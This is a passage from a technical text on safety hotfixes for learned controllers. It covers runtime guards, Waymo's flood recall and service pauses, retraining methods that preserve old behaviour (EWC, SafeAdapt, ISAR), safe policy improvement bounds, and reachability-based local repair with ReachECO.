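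The guard's protection depends on the numbers it receives. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres to stop closing the gap. With 35 metres left, the guard would calculate that it had 10 metres to spare, when a collision was already unavoidable. The assumption behind the table also fails if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Because the car holds each action for a tenth of a second, a real guard needs an extra margin like the one in the Simplex example. A guard that takes its distance estimate from the car's camera offers little protection against an attacker who can mislead that camera.

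The standards body ASTM International describes this switching arrangement for aircraft in its standard practice F3269. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. The practice treats the learned controller as a "complex function" that developers cannot fully verify by conventional means. They surround it with an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor that compares the aircraft's state with set limits, a switch, and one or more recovery functions. A recovery function might climb away from the ground or return the aircraft to a permitted area. Developers must show that these parts are as dependable as the hazard requires, but the complex function can meet a lower standard.

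This is useful for urgent patches because changing the learned controller need not mean redoing the whole safety case. The developer must still check that the patched controller respects the guard's assumptions, such as how sharply it can turn between two checks. A maker that already has a guard on board can tighten its limits within hours. But F3269 does not make a guard quick to add, so a maker that starts designing one after an accident will probably need another interim measure first.

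### What guards cost

Full braking lowers the closing speed and therefore the gap that the Simplex rule requires, so control may return to the policy as soon as a tenth of a second later. If the policy still drives on, it will soon trigger the guard again, and the passengers will feel the car jerk. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, addressed this frequent switching because it can cause undesirable behaviour and reduce performance. They used data from the guard's interventions to repair the policy while changing it as little as possible, so that the guard would intervene less often. Their experiments showed that this works even when the guard has only an approximate model of the system. An easier remedy is to require a larger margin before returning control, but then the backup drives for longer.

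The fallback action can also be wrong. In the side-traffic scenario that Guan and Li examined, braking harder led to a collision and speeding up avoided it, so a guard that could only brake would not have helped.

A precaution that causes little delay for one vehicle can cause long delays across a fleet. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm before they proceed, a precaution that dates from the company's early deployment. During the San Francisco power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and Waymo says a surge in requests created a backlog that added to congestion. If staff can answer 30 requests a minute and 50 arrive each minute, 600 are waiting after half an hour, and the next car will wait 20 minutes. Waymo had found the precaution effective in smaller outages, when staff could presumably keep up with requests.

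### Waymo's flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. The water swept it into a creek in San Antonio. The sensors had worked. The defect was that, on faster roads, the software might slow the car for a flooded lane without stopping it.

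Waymo narrowed the operating scope of all 3,791 affected driving systems the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, while the final remedy was still in development. A rollback would probably not have helped, because the recall covers systems produced since March 2022 and the NHTSA report identifies no earlier version free of the fault. On 11 May, NHTSA replied in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo had to amend its report because it did not describe the remedy.

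Waymo also stopped carrying passengers in San Antonio. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported on 13 May that the cars were driving without riders and that service would probably resume that week. It also reported that another empty Waymo had become stranded in flood water earlier in April, an incident missing from the recall's chronology. Service had not resumed by 22 May, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026).

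By then a serious storm had tested the interim measure. On 20 May more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a trip by Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, whose Waymo got stuck three times. It first got stuck while pulling over for safety in a flooded church car park. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and later took the more deeply flooded of two lanes under a bridge. Waymo said only one car in the city needed recovery and a handful of others were "temporarily waylaid". It also said the flooding began before the National Weather Service had sent a flash flood advisory, one of the signals the company uses to prepare for severe weather.

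The restriction did not keep Waymo's cars out of flood water. Whether it failed at its stated purpose is less clear, because the recall concerned faster roads and one of Knudsen's three stops was in a car park. Either a late warning or a narrow definition could explain what happened, and both are problems for an interim measure. A late warning leaves cars on roads they should have avoided, and a definition based too closely on the first accident leaves out similar hazards on slower streets.

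Waymo then suspended service in six US cities (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026), and passengers in Atlanta waited a week for it to resume (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause*, 2026). Floods disrupted the service again in San Francisco on 18 November, when several robotaxis caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). One car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). Stopping was much better than driving into the water, but it still made the traffic worse. Before the next storms, Waymo paused its whole Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). The city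 was already asking people to avoid nonessential travel, so the pause probably inconvenienced passengers less than usual.

### Testing the interim measure

An interim measure usually gets less testing than the patch because it goes out faster. But engineers can do much of the testing it needs with records the maker already has. For a restriction that depends on weather alerts, they can list past floods in the service area and compare the time of each alert with the time the water arrived. If cars need 25 minutes to finish their trips or turn back, an alert 10 minutes before the water arrives is too late for some of them. If only 30 of 50 past floods came with enough notice, the maker should not assume that the restriction removes more than about 60% of the danger, and should set the patch deadline accordingly.

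The same exercise should include hazards that the signal cannot detect. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, and got no answer. No weather alert would cover that case, so the car has to recognise the water and respond safely. Testers should also cut off the weather data and check that the restriction stays in force.

A restriction can also cause regressions. Closing fast roads sends cars through smaller streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians and perhaps more low underpasses. Engineers can replay last month's trips on the new map, list the roads the cars would now use more often, and run the existing test scenarios for those roads. A planned stop needs a rehearsal with the remote staff and many vehicles at once, because a test with one car cannot reveal a backlog or a traffic jam.

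To test a guard, engineers can replace the policy with one that always chooses the most dangerous action, and check that the guard still prevents a collision even when the brakes are worn, the road is wet and the distance reading is several metres wrong. They then need to run the real policy in ordinary traffic and count how often the guard intervenes and how many scenarios that passed without the guard now fail. For a rollback, the maker should run the old version through every test added since its release, including the security tests.

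After release, the maker should count the occasions on which the measure was needed, because days without an incident can be misleading. A dry month without trouble is little evidence that a flood restriction works. The maker should record how many storms occurred while the restriction was in place, how many cars it kept off flooded roads, and how many encountered floodwater anyway.

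## Retraining a controller while protecting what it does correctly

Once an interim measure is in force, engineers can start repairing the policy itself. The most direct method is fine-tuning, which resumes training on situations where the controller failed, each paired with what it should have done. The optimiser lowers a loss, L_fail(θ), that measures how badly the policy handles those situations but not how it behaves elsewhere.

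Searching systematically for failures provides better examples for retraining. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) uses reachability analysis, which examines whole sets of states rather than single runs, to find unsafe regions and then retrains the network on them. It reports that this method repaired every network tested, in aircraft collision avoidance and rocket landing, with negligible loss of performance. However, a small average loss can still include new failures in particular situations.

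In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) tested agents playing Super Mario Bros. at points where a wrong move is fatal. They gathered recordings of safe play near every failure and retrained each agent on an equal mix of those recordings and its own play. On level 4, the first round of retraining fixed most of the failing tests but caused failures elsewhere, and overall safety fell. A second round fixed most of the remaining failures. On level 3, the first round brought test failures close to zero, but the agents then died at a point that no test covered. A maker should therefore plan for at least two rounds of retraining and for tests well away from the original fault.

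### Replaying old cases and penalising change

The usual safeguard is replay, which mixes stored examples of correct behaviour into training. The loss becomes L_fail + β·L_old, where L_old measures performance on the stored examples and β sets how much they count. *RoboCoEvo* (2026), a method for retraining robots on their failures, draws equal numbers of original demonstrations and corrective examples to protect correct behaviour.

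Replay protects a situation only if the stored examples include it or something similar, and the policy can still change widely elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues tried three retraining methods on their car-following controller. The two that used replay changed its output in more states than the third did, although the controllers they produced passed a proof of safety.

A second safeguard penalises distance from the old parameters. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

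L_fail(θ) + (λ/2)·Σᵢ Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

where Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the old behaviour is to parameter i. Parameters that matter little to the old behaviour can move cheaply. Once engineers have calculated F, they no longer need the old data.

The penalty makes harmful changes less likely but cannot rule them out. Suppose a single parameter has F = 1, and the old behaviour breaks if the parameter moves by more than 0.1. If the failures pull on it with a constant force g, it settles at a distance of g/λ from its old value. With λ = 10 and g = 0.5, it moves by 0.05 and nothing breaks. If engineers give the failures four times the weight because the fault is serious, it moves by 0.2 and the old behaviour breaks. Engineers who increase this weight may therefore need to raise λ as well.

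### Hard limits on the parameters

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, replaced the penalty with fixed limits on each parameter. They first list every state in which at least one action is dangerous, together with the safe actions in that state. A program then sets an interval around each parameter's old value, making the intervals as wide as it can while still proving that every combination of values inside them leads to a safe choice in every listed state. After each training step, the program moves any parameter that has left its interval back to the edge.

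The proof relies on a test of the policy's action probabilities. Suppose three of four actions are safe. If their combined probability is above 3/4, at least one of them has a probability above 1/4, while the unsafe action has a probability below 1/4. The most probable action is therefore safe, and the controller always takes that action. With m safe actions, the threshold is m/(1 + m).

In one of the experiments, all of which used small grid worlds, an agent learned to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, was retrained on a lake with the holes in different places, and was then tested again on the first. After plain fine-tuning, only 10% of runs on the first lake were safe. Elastic weight consolidation raised this to 60%, and the hard limits raised it to 100%. All three methods fully solved the new lake. The plainly fine-tuned agent still chose safely in 88% of the dangerous states,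 but a single bad choice on its usual path was enough to make a run unsafe. The agent with hard limits reached the goal on the first lake in only 90% of runs, because the guarantee covered safety and not success.

This method requires a finite list of states and an old policy that is safe in all of them. A controller that needs a safety patch is unsafe in some states. Engineers could leave those states off the list and protect the controller's behavior in the rest, but every experiment in the paper started from a safe policy.

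*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) developed the underlying technique for machine-learning models in general and tested it on tasks such as image classification and hate speech detection. The paper argues that replay and penalties cannot remove the need to revalidate an updated model, because neither gives a guarantee. Its permitted region does not depend on the update, so a maker could compute the region before any fault appears and would only have to apply it in an emergency. But the region may be too small to contain a fix. The guarantee also covers only average performance on the old task, so performance can still get worse in individual cases, and it holds only with a stated probability because the average is estimated from a finite sample.

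### Accepting a policy only if it is probably better

Safe policy improvement sets a condition on the result of the retraining. In the definition given by Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, an algorithm receives the old policy and records of its past operation, and must produce a new policy for which

Pr( V(new) ≥ V(old) − ζ ) > 1 − δ

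V is the expected total reward, ζ is the loss the maker will tolerate, and δ is the permitted chance of being wrong. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet this condition without being an improvement, because ζ allows it to be slightly worse.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses a stricter rule, adopting the new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its gain in value over the old one, V(new) − V(old), is above zero. If the estimated gain is 3 points with a standard error of 1, the 95% lower bound is about 1.4, so the rule adopts the new policy. With a standard error of 2, the bound is about −0.3, so it keeps the old one. In more than 2,000 repetitions, the rule accepted a worse policy at most 5% of the time. It outperformed the alternatives with about 1,000 samples or more, but a less cautious method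 did better with 500 or fewer.

These methods treat the old policy as the safe choice when the evidence is weak, but in an urgent repair the old policy contains the known hazard. If a patch fails the test, the maker should therefore keep the interim measure in place rather than return to normal operation.

A popular algorithm called SPIBB has a related weakness. It counts how often each action appears in the records for each state, and where the count is below a threshold, it keeps the old policy's probability for that action. Suppose the threshold is 50, and the records contain only three cases of hard braking behind a motorcycle because the faulty controller rarely did it. SPIBB cannot make hard braking more likely there, although that is the change the patch is meant to make. The maker would first have to collect more of these cases in a simulator or on a test track.

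The theoretical data requirement is also impractical. Engelen and colleagues quote a bound under which the threshold could be as high as about 32 million records for each action in each state. That figure is for a problem with 4,000 states and five actions, a maximum total reward of 10, a tolerated loss of 1 and 95% confidence, where each step's reward counts for 5% less than the previous step's. They note that researchers commonly set the threshold by hand instead. Their method pools records from states that share an unknown probability, such as the chance of slipping, and needs orders of magnitude less data.

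*Deep SPI* (2025) extends safe policy improvement to deep networks by limiting the ratio between the new and old probability of each action. With a limit of 2, one update could raise the chance of hard braking from 1% to at most 2%. A policy that almost never takes the right action would need several updates to learn it.

Repeated patches weaken the guarantee. The method in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) lets the user choose both the minimum performance and the confidence level. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) gives the chance of accepting a bad policy over k rounds as at most k·δ, where δ is the limit for one round. With δ at 5%, ten patches raise the limit to 50%. The true risk may be lower, but a maker that expects ten patches and wants 95% confidence in all of them should set δ at 0.5% for each.

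The more serious problem for a safety patch is that V is an average. Given enough data, the earlier hypothetical patch that fixed 120 scenarios and broke 40 would pass easily.

### Repair with preservation

In 2023, Lu and colleagues made the protection of individual cases part of the problem itself. Under the old policy π, let S_s(π) be the starting states from which the system completes its task and S_f(π) those from which it fails. The "repair with preservation" problem is to find a new policy π′ that

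- maximises the volume of S_f(π) from which π′ succeeds,
- subject to S_s(π) ⊆ S_s(π′), so that every previously successful start stays successful.

The old policy itself satisfies the constraint, so a solution always exists, even if the best one is to change nothing.

Since there are infinitely many starting states, the method divides them into small regions and runs a verifier called Verisig on each. A pass proves that every start in the region succeeds, but a region that does not pass may contain no failures. The method also simulates 100 random starts in each region. Regions that pass verification are protected, and those with at least one simulated failure are targeted for repair. Regions with neither a proof nor a known failure belong to neither group.

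The Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR) algorithm needs a robustness score, ρ, that measures how well each run went. The score is positive if the run succeeds and negative if it fails. One of the two test systems is a simulated underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. Each run's score is its smallest margin from either limit, so a run that comes within 12 metres of the pipe scores 2, and one that comes within 9.7 metres scores −0.3.

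ISAR repairs one region at a time, starting with the one whose average score is highest, since it is probably the easiest. It tries to increase

E(θ) = (average ρ over the region's failing samples) + λ·(average log ρ over the protected samples)

The second term is a log barrier. The logarithm of 2 is 0.7 and that of 0.001 is −6.9, so E falls as a protected run gets close to failure. The logarithm is undefined for a run that fails, so ISAR substitutes a large negative number such as −1,000.

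The search uses simulated annealing, which changes the parameters at random and sometimes accepts a worse result in order to escape from dead ends. At each step ISAR adds a little noise to every parameter and calculates Δ, the change in E. If Δ is zero or positive, the step passes the first check. If Δ is negative, it passes with probability

exp(Δ/τ)

where τ, the temperature, starts at 1 and falls by 5% after each of 100 steps. (Lu and colleagues print the exponent with the opposite sign, which would give probabilities above 1.) A step with Δ = −0.5 has a 61% chance of passing at the start and about 0.15% after 50 steps.

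ISAR then makes a second check, rejecting the step if any protected sample now has a negative score. The barrier alone would protect these samples only weakly. The underwater vehicle had 141 protected regions and therefore 14,100 protected samples, so with λ = 1 a single broken sample lowers E by only about 0.07, which a modest gain in the region under repair could outweigh.

When a region's failures disappear, ISAR adds the region to the protected group and moves on to the next. It reruns Verisig on every region only at the end, because doing so at each step would take far too long.

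### What ISAR repaired and what it broke

The other test system was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must first back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the opposite one. Lu and colleagues divided the vehicle's starting states into 2,000 regions and the car's into 900. They compared ISAR against annealing without the safeguards and against gradient ascent, which follows the slope of E instead of trying random changes.

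| Method | Vehicle: failing regions repaired (of 896) | Vehicle: verified regions lost (of 141) | Car: failing regions repaired (of 523) | Car: verified regions lost (of 366) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Annealing without safeguards | 730 | 9 | 189 | 29 |
| ISAR | 730 | 0 | 123 | 0 |

Gradient ascent found no acceptable change. On the vehicle, every step size tested made at least one protected run fail. Protecting correct runs prevented no repairs on the vehicle, but it prevented about a third of the possible repairs on the car, where different starting points need more dissimilar behaviour. The vehicle's faults were also slight. In an average failing region, the worst sampled run crossed the limit by 24 centimetres.

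A "lost" region no longer passes verification, but it does not necessarily fail. After annealing without safeguards, the vehicle had 166 failing regions, the same number as were left unrepaired, so the nine lost regions had no failures among their samples. The car had 363 failing regions, 29 more than the 334 left unrepaired, and at least 18 of those 29 must have previously passed.

The same arithmetic shows that ISAR does not reliably protect regions that had neither a proof nor a known failure before the repair. It left the car with 410 failing regions, although only 400 of the original ones remained unrepaired. Every protected region still passed verification, so the other ten must have been among the car's 11 regions of this kind. On the vehicle, none of the 963 such regions acquired a sampled failure, perhaps because the repair was gentler. A maker could reduce the risk by also protecting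 the samples in unproved regions, but the search would be slower and might repair fewer regions.

A region can also count as repaired without a proof. The vehicle's number of verified regions rose from 141 to 173, so at most 32 of its 730 repairs are proved, and the rest rely on 100 simulated runs each. The car's number rose from 366 to 469, so up to 103 of its 123 repairs may be proved.

### Fitting the proof into a hotfix

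Verification took an average of 233 seconds per region for the vehicle, or about 130 processor-hours for all 2,000 regions. Lu and colleagues used 40 processors, which would cut this to a little over three hours if the work divides evenly. Mountain Car took 1,960 seconds per region, or about 490 processor-hours, which would take about half a day on the same processors. ISAR needs to verify all the regions once before the repair and again after it. A maker can complete the first verification before any fault appears and keep the results with each release.

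The second pass is fast enough for a hotfix due within a day or two, but not for one due in an hour. It also leaves little time to recover from a failure, because if a protected region did not pass, the search and the proof would have to be repeated with denser sampling or a higher λ. No protected region failed in either case. Checking the protected regions first would reveal any regressions sooner. For the vehicle's 141 regions, that would take about nine processor-hours, or roughly a quarter of an hour on 40 processors.

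These times are for tiny networks, with about 1,200 parameters for the vehicle and 340 for the car. The driving model that Gao and colleagues retrained has 385 million. ISAR changes all parameters at random, which seems unlikely to find a good repair in a reasonable time when there are millions of them. Adding inputs would also increase the computing time. The vehicle's regions come from dividing its distance from the pipe into 100 steps and its heading into 20. Dividing a third quantity into 20 steps would make 40,000 regions and raise the verification time to about 2,600 processor-hours. According to the ISAR paper's analysis, the search time grows with the square of the number of regions, so the search could take up to 400 times as long.

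### Comparison with other repairs

In a 2025 follow-up, Lu and colleagues compared ISAR with five existing methods on the same two systems. Two of the methods, STLGym and F-MDP, use reinforcement learning to fine-tune the controller from the failed starts. On the vehicle, the best version of each repaired 81.3% and 80.2% of the failing regions, close to ISAR's 81.4%, but both broke verified regions. The broken regions were the ones farthest from the failures, in a part of the state space that the retraining had not visited. On the car, one version of STLGym repaired 23.9% of the failing regions, slightly more than ISAR's 23.5%, but broke 89.1% of the verified ones. Kresse and colleagues also found training with STLGym unstable, and none of their retrained car-following controllers was safe in every simulated run.

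Two other methods imitate a conventional controller that plans ahead. One retrains only the last layer of the network, while the other retrains all of it but keeps the parameter changes small. On the vehicle, neither broke a verified region, though both repaired fewer than ISAR did. On the car, they lost 89.1% and 91.3% of the verified regions, so small parameter changes evidently do not guarantee small changes in outcome. However, the training data was very poor, because the conventional controller succeeded from only two of the 8,173 failed starts it was tried on.

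The fifth method is a runtime guard that intervenes when it predicts a failure, but its predictions were often wrong. For the vehicle, its overrides corrected 26.6% of the failed starts and caused failures from 4.9% of the successful ones. For the car, they corrected only 3.1% of the failed starts and caused failures from 41.8% of the successful ones.

ISAR was the only method that repaired failures in both systems without losing a verified region. Its safeguards lengthened the search from 27 seconds to 26 minutes on the vehicle and from 15 seconds to 6 minutes on the car, but verification takes much longer. The other methods were not designed to preserve old behaviour and did not replay successful starts during training. The comparison is good evidence against fine-tuning on failures alone, but it does not show that ISAR would beat fine-tuning with well-chosen replay, which is simpler and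 already works on large networks.

The simulations and proofs also assume the equations of motion are correct and, for the vehicle, that measurement noise is negligible. If the real vehicle turns more slowly than its equations predict, a run with a score just above zero may fail in the water even though its region passed verification. Engineers could allow for this by requiring protected runs to keep a margin of, for example, half a metre instead of zero, and by repeating the verification with a range of turning rates. Both steps would probably reduce the number of regions ISAR can repair.

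## Adding a local patch and proving the patched controller safe

ISAR and the other retraining methods change parameters that the controller uses in every situation, so engineers then have to find out what else has changed. A local patch leaves the policy as it is and adds a correction that acts only in a small set of states. If the old controller completed a run without entering those states, the patched controller will repeat the run exactly under the same conditions. A regression can therefore occur only in runs that enter those states.

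Deciding where to put the correction is difficult because the mistake may come many steps before the crash. One approach is to try to prove the controller safe and work back from the point where the proof fails.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes a set containing every state the closed-loop system can enter from given starting states, working forward one step at a time.

Suppose the car follower's gap is between 30 and 31 metres and its relative speed is between −20 and −19 m/s. These ranges form a box, and the policy brakes at 5 m/s² throughout it. Applying the equations of motion to the box's extremes gives the post-image, the set of states one step later. After 0.1 seconds, the gap is between 28.025 and 29.125 metres and the relative speed is between −19.5 and −18.5 m/s. The program then looks up the policy's action for the new box and repeats the calculation.

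The new box is slightly too large because it includes impossible states. For example, it pairs a gap of 28.025 metres with a closing speed of 18.5 m/s, but only a car that was closing at 20 m/s can have that gap, and that car is now closing at 19.5 m/s. A set that contains every real state and some impossible ones is called an over-approximation. If it contains no collision, no real run can end in a collision.

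The program also has to cover the time between decisions, because checking only the decision points can miss a crash. The simulated car in the experiment by Kresse and colleagues can brake at 100 m/s². If it is 10 centimetres from the vehicle ahead and closing at 5 m/s, full braking brings the gap back to 10 centimetres at the next decision, but halfway through the step the car is 2.5 centimetres inside the other vehicle.

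A proof that covers 200 steps of 0.1 seconds normally applies only to those 20 seconds. It extends to all later time if the computation reaches a fixed point, where the newest set of states lies inside the previous one. Any step from the previous set is then safe and ends in that same set, so every later step is safe too.

With an ordinary neural network, the program must also bound the outputs the network can produce across each box, which adds more impossible states. Kresse and colleagues avoid this by using controllers that divide the state space into a finite grid of cells and give one fixed action in each. For the car, a cell covers roughly 2.5 metres of gap and 5 m/s of speed. The program splits any box that crosses a cell boundary.

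### Why a failed proof is not a proof of failure

Splitting soon produces too many boxes, so the program merges boxes that lie in the same cell. This can make the proof fail even when every original box is safe. Take a car that can brake at 8 m/s². One box contains gaps of at least 25 metres and closing speeds of up to 18 m/s, from which the car needs about 20 metres to avoid a collision. Another contains gaps of at least 27 metres and closing speeds of up to 20.5 m/s, from which it needs about 26 metres. Both boxes are safe, but the smallest box that covers them also includes a gap of 25 metres at a closing speed of 20.5 m/s, from which the car cannot avoid a crash. The proof fails because of this combination, which is in neither original box.

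Smaller boxes reduce such false alarms but take longer to process, because halving every side of a four-dimensional box makes 16 boxes. No algorithm can settle the question exactly for every system of this general kind, so some imprecision is unavoidable. After a failed proof, the engineers know that the controller may be unsafe and roughly where to look. They can repeat the analysis more finely in that region, search it for a real crash, or repair the controller anyway.

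### Barrier certificates

A certificate is a mathematical object whose checked properties prove that a controller stays safe. The most common kind for this purpose, a barrier certificate, is a function B that assigns a number to every state and satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
- B(x′) ≤ λ·B(x) for every state x that is not unsafe, where x′ is the state one step later and λ is a constant between 0 and 1

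The system starts with a value of zero or less. The last condition keeps the value at or below zero, because multiplying it by λ cannot make it positive. Unsafe states have positive values, so the system never reaches them.

For the car follower, a natural choice is B = c²/(2A) − p, where c is the closing speed, A the hardest available braking and p the gap. (The runtime guard described earlier used the same formula with the sign reversed.) With a gap of 45 metres, a closing speed of 20 m/s and A = 8 m/s², B is −20. If λ is 0.95, the next value of B must be −19 or less. Braking at 5 m/s² gives −19.3, which passes, but braking at 1 m/s² gives −18.3, which fails. If λ is 0.9, the limit is −18 and braking at 1 m/s² also passes, at least in this state, so a policy that fails with one certificate may pass with another.

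Each check covers a single step, so the verifier doesn't need to follow sets of states through time. The hard part is finding B. Researchers often train a second neural network as B, then verify that it meets the conditions. Changing the policy can break the last condition, and a newly discovered hazard can break the condition on unsafe states, so a maker has to recheck the certificate after either event.

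### Earlier local repairs

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2022) introduced REASSURE, a repair method for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its inputs into regions and computes a single linear formula in each. REASSURE builds a small patch network for the region that contains the faulty input and adds the patch's output to the original network's. The patch is guaranteed to correct the output for that input, and it also corrects undetected faults in the same region. It does not change outputs for inputs away from the region.

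*Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) presents a method for repairing controllers in a closed loop. The method requires a network whose output is always one of a list of linear functions, each with its own parameters. Given a state from which the next step is unsafe, it finds the function in use there and adjusts its coefficients until the next step is safe. It also limits the size of the coefficients, which bounds how far the system can travel from the states already proved safe, so their safety proof still holds. A separate calculation ensures that the network still selects the repaired function at the faulty state.

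Both methods correct a single decision. REASSURE must be given the right output, and Safe-by-Repair checks only one step ahead. If a crash is already unavoidable by then, neither method can move the correction to an earlier step.

### How ReachECO finds the step to change

Kresse and colleagues named their method ReachECO after engineering change orders, small modifications chip designers make to a finished circuit instead of redesigning it. The method alternates between moving forward through the reachability analysis and searching backward for a repair.

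Going forward, it stops at any box from which the policy's action could cause a collision or lead into the losing set, which contains the states from which no available action can prevent an eventual collision. Engineers can supply this set if they know it. Otherwise, ReachECO starts with the collisions and adds to the set as it goes.

It then tries other actions from the failing box. If none works, ReachECO goes back to the preceding box and looks for an action that allows a safe continuation one step longer. Suppose the car that can brake at 8 m/s² is closing steadily at 20 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 2 metres per step. The analysis first fails at a gap of 2 metres, where full braking is too late. The search goes back through gaps of 4 metres, 6 metres and so on until it reaches 26 metres, 12 steps earlier, where full braking works because it needs 25 metres. Since one action can lead into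 several cells, the search must find a safe next action for each of them.

Each successful search produces a constraint, which lists the acceptable actions along the safe continuation. Constraints from different failures can conflict. When steering around obstacles, for example, fixing one failure might require a left turn in a cell where fixing another requires a right turn, but each cell can have only one action. A general-purpose constraint solver looks for actions that satisfy every constraint and stay close to the original policy. After 60 seconds, it returns the best choice found so far. If no actions satisfy every constraint, ReachECO moves the conflicting constraints back to earlier steps, where the car may still have other options.

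The new actions lead to new states, so the forward analysis resumes from the earliest step that the repair could have affected. The process ends when the analysis reaches a fixed point or its time limit without finding a failure.

### An exact patch in the circuit

The repaired controller computes

π′(x) = π₀(x) + Σ g_q(x)·Δ_q

where π₀ is the original policy, g_q(x) is 1 if x lies in repaired cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the correction stored for that cell. The sum covers only the repaired cells. Everywhere else the correction is exactly zero, so the output is identical to the original's, bit for bit.

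This is possible because the controllers are digital circuits made mainly of small lookup tables. The controllers already compare each input with a series of thresholds, so the patch can reuse those comparisons to recognise a cell. For the car, the patch needed 129 lookup tables on average when the losing set was known, about a tenth as many as the controller, and it added no delay.

### What the theorems guarantee

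The soundness theorem applies to any controller that ReachECO returns as certified. No run of that controller that starts in the chosen set can enter an unsafe state within the proved number of steps. If the analysis reached a fixed point, no such run can ever enter an unsafe state.

According to the termination theorem, ReachECO always stops, either with a certified controller or with the answer "unknown". Each repair rules out the controller that has just failed, and a finite grid with a finite list of actions allows only finitely many controllers. Fine-tuning on counterexamples has no such guarantee and may fix and break the same behaviour indefinitely. The theorem does not guarantee a result before a hotfix deadline, because the number of possible controllers can be extremely large. It assumes that the constraint solver never misses a solution that exists.

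A further theorem shows that if ReachECO tries every action, it will find a controller that passes its analysis whenever one exists on the same grid. Kresse and colleagues call exhaustive search "largely aspirational" because there may be too many actions to try. In practice, "unknown" can mean that no repair exists, or that the search was too narrow, the analysis too conservative or the grid too coarse to find one.

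### Results in three simulated tasks

ReachECO certified all five car-following controllers, with a fixed point in every case. The starting states covered about 96% of the states, at gaps of up to 100 metres, from which braking could still prevent a collision. The repaired controllers had no collisions in 1,000 test runs each, and the mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Avoiding the 2,000-point collision penalty accounts for only about a third of that gain. Most of the rest is probably reward that the original controllers lost in the runs where they crashed, so the increase does not show that the cars drive more smoothly.

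| Repair | Passed the proof? | Time (seconds) | States with a changed output | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO, losing set known | Yes | 2 | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning the same controllers, losing set known | Yes | 25 | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning ReLU networks, losing set known | Yes | 1,760 | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE patch on one ReLU network, losing set known | Could not be checked | 88 | 1.2% | 0.003 |
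| ReachECO, only collisions known | Yes | 19 | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| STLGym fine-tuning of a ReLU network, only collisions known | No | 47 | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The fourth column counts even tiny changes. Fine-tuning the ReLU networks altered almost six times as many states as ReachECO did, but the average change was the same size. The comparison is not exact, because these networks are a different type from the controllers that ReachECO repaired. The main advantage of the local patch is that it keeps more of the old behaviour exactly the same, so fewer old test results are in doubt.

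REASSURE changed less than any other method, partly because its starting network was safer than most of the others. But the verification program did not support networks with a patch attached, so nobody could check the closed loop. A maker should confirm that its verifier supports patch networks before using them.

Knowing the losing set also saves time. In a smaller version of the problem, with gaps of up to 30 metres, verification and repair took 163 seconds when ReachECO had no information about the set, 29 seconds when it built up the set as it ran, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set from the start. For a hotfix, this is a good reason to compute all or part of the set before any fault appears.

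In Car2D, an obstacle-avoidance task, ReachECO repaired the controller that had completed 1,000 sampled runs safely but failed the safety proof. It changed 39 of the controller's 40,000 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. The sampled runs almost never visited some of the repaired cells, so they are weak evidence that those cells were safe. If those cells were already safe, the repair changed some harmless behaviour to obtain the proof.

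The third task was docking a spacecraft, with four quantities to track (two for position and two for velocity) over more than 850 one-second steps. None of the entrants in a 2025 verification competition had certified the full set of starting states for this task. ReachECO certified three controllers for a larger set of starting states, taking between 15 and 65 minutes for each. Before the repair, the worst of the three was unsafe in about a quarter of sampled runs from that larger set. The repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

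Tests and proofs gave different results for the other two docking controllers. One never failed in a sampled run, but ReachECO had to change five of its cells before it passed verification. The other passed verification unchanged but failed in 4.4% of runs that began on a circle 130 metres from the dock. All of the failed runs started outside the region the proof covered. A release record should therefore state the exact starting set next to the word "certified".

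### Repairing only part of a certificate

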